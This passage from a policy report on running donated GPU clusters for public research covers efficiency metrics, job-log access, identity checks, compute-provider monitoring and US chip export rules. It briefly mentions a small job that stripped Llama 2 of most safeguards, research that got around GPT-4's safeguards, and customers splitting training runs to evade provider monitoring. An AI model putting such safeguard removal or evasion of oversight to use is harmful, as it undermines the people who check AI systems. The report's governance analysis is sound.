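Utilisation, unlike occupancy, counts only the capacity that does useful computation. Suppose a cluster has 100 GPUs, which gives it 2,400 GPU-hours a day. Users reserve 2,160 of them, but their programs keep the GPUs working for only 1,080, because some jobs are waiting for data and others have asked for more GPUs than they can use. Occupancy is 90 per cent and utilisation is 45 per cent. Zachariadis and colleagues propose dividing one by the other to measure efficiency:

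efficiency = utilisation / occupancy = 45 / 90 = 0.5

The cluster looks nearly full, yet half of the reserved time produces nothing. Under the earlier assumptions, a reused A100 cost $2.05 for each H100-hour's worth of work it could do. If half of the reserved time were idle, each H100-hour's worth of work it actually did would cost $4.10. Rented GPUs can sit idle too, but a user who pays the rent has more reason to release them.

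Most programmes deduct the time a job reserves from the researcher's award, even if the GPUs sit idle. This may do little to discourage excessive requests, because the award is usually free and any hours left when it expires are worth nothing to the researcher. Researchers also have a reason to request too much, since a job can fail if it requests too little, and the excess mostly harms whoever is next in the queue.

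Checks based on reserved time can make the problem worse. DiRAC reviews large projects that use less than 80 per cent of their award and small ones that use less than 50 per cent. Suppose two large projects each receive 100,000 GPU-hours and need 60,000. The first runs its jobs carefully and returns 40,000, which triggers a review. The second reserves twice as many GPUs as its programs can use until its award runs out, so it appears to have made full use of its time and avoids a review.

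NASA deals with unused time by allocating about 140 per cent of its supercomputers' capacity, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA’s High-End Computing Capabilities* (2024). Small jobs benefit because they fit into gaps, but large ones wait. A team working on a rocket to bring samples back from Mars waited three weeks for simulations it needed for major reviews.

The efficiency ratio also has weaknesses. Training Pythia-1B with default settings took more than twice as many GPU-hours as training it with efficient ones, but the two runs could score equally well if the steward counted only the hours when the GPUs were busy. Counting the operations the chips completed would reveal most of the difference, but it wouldn't show whether an experiment was valuable. Zachariadis and colleagues therefore want programmes to report at least one measure of results alongside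 the ratio.

A steward also shouldn't apply one target to every use. A student's GPU sits idle while they read an error message, but they still need it for the lesson. The scarce resource differs between facilities. At JASMIN, a British centre for environmental data, it is storage, so measuring processor time would miss the main cause of waste.

### Common data and the logs that nobody could release

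Zachariadis and colleagues make three recommendations about measurement for Britain's research computers:

1. *A common record for every job.* It would show the processors, GPUs, memory and time that the user requested and the amounts the job consumed, along with the project and whether the job finished. When a facility refuses a request, it would record the reason without naming the applicant.
2. *A standard efficiency measure.* Every facility would report the ratio of utilisation to occupancy.
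3. *Checks after use.* Facilities would compare what people requested with what they used, and persistent over-requesting would gently lower a user's future priority. Users could appeal, and newcomers would have a grace period.

The researchers estimate that setting up all three would cost about £280,000, which they describe as a first planning figure. DiRAC alone spends roughly £2 million a year on electricity, more than a third of its operating budget, and reserved GPUs draw some power even when idle. Better records could pay for themselves within a few years if they saved a few per cent of the electricity at several facilities.

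The best evidence that a common record is needed is that the project could not obtain any British job logs. The researchers had offered to have identities removed before the data left each facility, and had also asked for anonymised reasons for rejection. The operators were willing to talk, but cited privacy, administration and the effort involved. Some requests were still open when the researchers published their report.

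This shows that British facilities had no routine way to let outsiders check how people use public machines, even outsiders with public funding who were studying that very question. It doesn't show that the facilities are hiding misuse. Publishing such data is possible, since the American dataset the project used instead covers about 20.9 million jobs on three university systems. A new steward can avoid the problem by telling users, when they accept an award, that it will publish disguised job records after a fixed delay.

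### What benefit-cost ratios can and can't tell a funder

Governments often justify supercomputers with a benefit-cost ratio, which divides the estimated benefits by the cost. Zachariadis and colleagues collected two for British public machines:

| Programme | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| National and regional supercomputers funded by EPSRC, a research council | 6.5 to 19.5 | Ten-year return on the council's investment, estimated by London Economics |
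| Met Office, the national weather service | 9 | Comparison with doing nothing, after a 25 per cent allowance for optimism |

The evaluators used different methods and counted different things, so their figures don't establish that the research machines are twice as good an investment as the weather machine. The Met Office expects a net social value of £13.74 billion from an investment of £1.2 billion. Dividing the first number by the second gives 11.5, but the Met Office's figure is 9, so it was calculated another way. The research council's highest estimate is three times its lowest, which suggests that the choice of method affects the result at least as much as the choice of machine.

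The choice of which costs to count can by itself double the ratio of value to cost for donated hardware. The 5,000 free A100s in the earlier example would cost $31.3 million to run for three years and supply computing that would cost $101 million to rent, a ratio of 3.2. At the eBay listing's asking price, the donor could have sold those GPUs for about $31 million. If an evaluator counts that lost sale as a cost to society, the ratio falls to 1.6. The first ratio is the right one for a recipient deciding whether to accept the gift, and the second is the right one for a government deciding whether to subsidise such gifts.

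Both British ratios are averages for whole programmes with established users and new machines, so they don't show what an extra used cluster would achieve. A funder judging repurposing needs a more direct comparison, such as between the results of similar projects that narrowly won and narrowly missed an award. The steward can make that comparison only if it keeps records of refusals.

### Knowing who the user is

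Bolden's fraud worked because officials trusted paperwork. He posed as 14 non-profit organisations. In one case he persuaded the head of a real non-profit to show him its documents, opened an account in its name and collected 41 computers from the Border Patrol. He sold the equipment, so the schools never got their computers, and he received a ten-year prison sentence.

A steward can prevent this kind of fraud at little expense by telephoning the institution on a number it finds independently, requiring a second official to confirm the request, and visiting before handing over anything valuable. Remote users need similar checks, because a criminal with a stolen university account can use GPUs for free without having to move a server.

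An audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General showed that identity checks and monitoring of the agency's supercomputer users weakened after the first login. More than 3,000 people used the supercomputers in 2023, and over half came from outside NASA. The auditors found that administrators read activity logs only occasionally and by hand, mainly to find out what was slowing the machines down. Security staff told the auditors that they had no part in approving outside users.

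The auditors were especially concerned about more than 700 foreign users, including permanent residents of the United States. They reported no wrongdoing by these users. Checking nationality is a poor substitute for monitoring account activity, because an American's stolen password is as dangerous as a foreigner's.

### Screening very large jobs

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) offers the most developed proposal for monitoring what customers run. It argues that companies that provide computing should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in the effort to stop money laundering. Providers would protect models and data from theft, keep records, verify who their customers are and what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules.

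Providers already hold much of the information they would need. They know who pays, and they can measure how heavily the chips and network are used. Heim and colleagues think providers could usually use these measurements to tell training from running a finished model, and to see how much computing a job has consumed. Providers can't tell from the measurements what data went into a model or whether its developer tested it for dangers. To find that out, they would need to see the customer's code and data, or use security technology that was still in development.

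Customers might also try to avoid detection by splitting one training run among several providers. Heim and colleagues consider this difficult for frontier models. If the reporting threshold is set just above the computing used to train the largest existing models, a developer using ten times as much would need more than ten providers, each with an enormous cluster.

Their case study was a 2023 order by President Biden, which set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. Public awards fall far below that. The largest that UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers on Isambard-AI is 1.4 million GPU-hours. At 990 trillion operations a second and 40 per cent efficiency, such an award would supply:

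1.4 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

A user would need fifty of these awards to reach the threshold. The order's separate rule for reporting large clusters started at 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 320,000 A100s. Neither rule would have applied to a repurposed cluster.

A steward therefore needs its own, lower threshold for review. It could have a person review any project expected to use more than 10²⁴ operations, which is about 2.2 million A100-hours, or all 5,000 GPUs in the earlier example for nearly three weeks. Few projects would reach that level, so the reviews would take little time. The steward should add up related awards so that a team can't avoid review by applying under several names.

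Stewards cannot identify small-scale misuse by the size of a job, because a job as small as the one that stripped Llama 2 of most of its safeguards looks like thousands of others. They can ask applicants about such work and check a random sample of projects afterwards, but they will miss some cases.

### What has happened since 2024

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the United States had built the full oversight scheme that Heim and colleagues wanted. American policy has since moved towards checking who uses the chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or certain other countries.

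Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 2,400 A100s. The rule adds together data centres that share work as a single system and can also apply when a data centre changes its customers after receiving the chips.

The rule matters most for chips outside the United States. A foreign steward with 5,000 American A100s could cross the threshold by giving about half of them to a company with a Chinese parent. A federation of foreign universities might have to count its machines together. An ordinary student project would fall far below the threshold, but the steward would still need to know who owns its commercial users.

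The rule's details may change, because the government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations whose remark implies that the export-control bureau hadn't written the rule itself.

The rule covers the part of the 2024 proposal about customers' identities. It doesn't require providers to check whether a training run is dangerous, and a company without a parent in a listed country can use as much computing as before. A steward can't rely on it to detect misuse by domestic users.

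### Privacy and the freedom to publish

Monitoring can harm honest users because job records can reveal an unpublished idea, a company's plans or the size of a hospital's patient database. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Stewards should follow the same rule. A steward can count GPU-hours without opening anyone's files, and should need a written reason and a second person's approval to look further.

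Safety research can look like an attack. One project on CAIS's cluster found a way around GPT-4's safeguards, and an automatic monitor might have stopped the work. If a team describes such an experiment in its application, the steward can record the approval in advance and tell the staff who watch for alarms.

The steward's checks also must not cover researchers' conclusions. The steward may check whether a team ran the approved experiment and stored a dangerous model safely, but it may not cut an award because the results embarrassed a donor or a minister. Publishing the permitted grounds for suspension in advance would make such retaliation easier to spot.

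Very strict controls can backfire. At NASA, some teams ignored or bypassed security measures that they thought would slow their research, and teams tired of waiting for shared machines bought their own. The team behind NASA's large Moon rocket spends about $250,000 a year on separate clusters. The agency's central technology office doesn't always know that such machines exist, so it can't monitor them. University researchers would be similarly tempted to set up a few GPUs of their own.

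### Donors, vendors and insiders

Capture occurs when the people who control a public resource run it for themselves or for a favoured group. It doesn't have to involve bribery. One Department of Energy programme gives research equipment directly to educational institutions and non-profits, and GAO reports that recipients hear about the programme by word of mouth or because they have just finished work for the department. Each gift may be sensible, but a college with no contacts never learns that the equipment is available.

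NASA's Science Mission Directorate manages the agency's supercomputers and is also their largest user, which creates a conflict of interest. The NASA Office of Inspector General found no management plan explaining how the agency divides computing time, and staff outside the directorate complained that they couldn't tell how the agency set priorities. The auditors didn't accuse the directorate of favouring itself, but without a written rule it couldn't have shown that it was being fair.

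A university that hosts a repurposed cluster would be in the same position. Its own professors would know the staff, hear about idle time first and perhaps sit on the review panel. Some advantage may be a fair return for providing the building. But the host should agree its share of computing time in writing and compete for any more.

Heim and colleagues see a similar danger when an AI developer and its computing provider are the same company or close partners, because both gain from false reports. They suggest outside inspections and protection for whistleblowers. These safeguards would also suit a steward whose main donor uses the machines. An agency that seizes hardware shouldn't run it, because people may suspect the agency of seizing property for its own benefit.

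Donors can influence a steward without asking for anything. If a company might give another thousand GPUs next year, staff may hesitate to approve a project that tests that company's models for deception. The earlier terms for the 5,000 GPUs required the donor to promise not to interfere, but such a promise doesn't remove this worry. Having reviewers who don't raise money helps, as does publishing how many proposals critical of donors' products are submitted and approved.

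Dependence on one vendor is harder to avoid. Davies and Vipra argue that control of large-scale computing helps determine who can take part in AI development. A steward with used A100s needs NVIDIA's software, and perhaps its help with repairs, for as long as the cluster runs. The steward can at least keep job records and user accounts in formats that other systems can read. It should also schedule a review of the cluster for a date before NVIDIA's support is likely to end.

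### A minimum set of rules

Each of these rules responds to a failure that has already happened or that a common way of measuring use makes likely.

| Rule | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Accept no machine without proof of title, and count the stock by serial number every year | Federal agencies didn't survey their property, and the GSA lost track of gifts |
| State resale value beside original price | Computers listed at $30.3 million were worth $7.2 million |
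| Confirm each recipient through contact details that the steward finds itself | One man posed as 14 non-profits |
| Advertise every machine and call for applications, and publish awards and reasons for refusal | Colleges learned of free equipment by word of mouth |
| Bar people from deciding on their own institution's requests, and publish the host's share | NASA's largest user also managed its supercomputers, without a written plan |
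| Record both reserved and useful GPU-hours | A wasteful project can look better than a careful one |
| Ask for a report after a year, and stop new awards until it arrives | The Department of Energy never asked some recipients for theirs |
| Have security staff check logs, and have a person review very large projects | NASA's administrators read logs mainly to improve speed |
| Take back machines that sit idle without good reason | A college put donated equipment in storage |
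| Let users and recipients appeal to somebody who took no part in the decision | A project that returns spare hours can trigger a review |

The transfer agreement has to include terms for recovering unused machines. Once a recipient owns a machine, the donor may have no way to get it back. The African project had no reasonable recourse against sites that left their clusters idle. A steward could keep ownership for the first two years and lend the hardware. If a site used almost none of its capacity for six months, the steward would first offer technical help. If nothing changed after three more months, it would move the machines to the next applicant on its list.

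Transporting a single old server might cost more than the server is worth. The steward could then let the site give it to a neighbouring college, or sell it and report the price.

The handling of appeals should also depend on the potential harm. A researcher accused of wasting GPU-hours can keep working during an appeal, because a few more wasted hours do little damage. If the steward suspects that an account is stolen or a job is dangerous, the steward should stop the job first, save its progress where that is safe, and decide the appeal within days. If the appeal succeeds, the steward should restore the lost hours and extend the deadline for using them.

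Two staff to administer these rules, at $150,000 a year each, would add $900,000 to the three-year cost of the 5,000-GPU cluster, or about 2 cents to its 85-cent cost per H100-hour. With them, a steward could detect idle machines, false identities and very large unauthorised training runs fairly reliably, but would still miss some small, deliberate misuse. The second half of premise 5 therefore holds for waste and large-scale abuse, but only partly for a careful user whose harmful project fits on a few GPUs.
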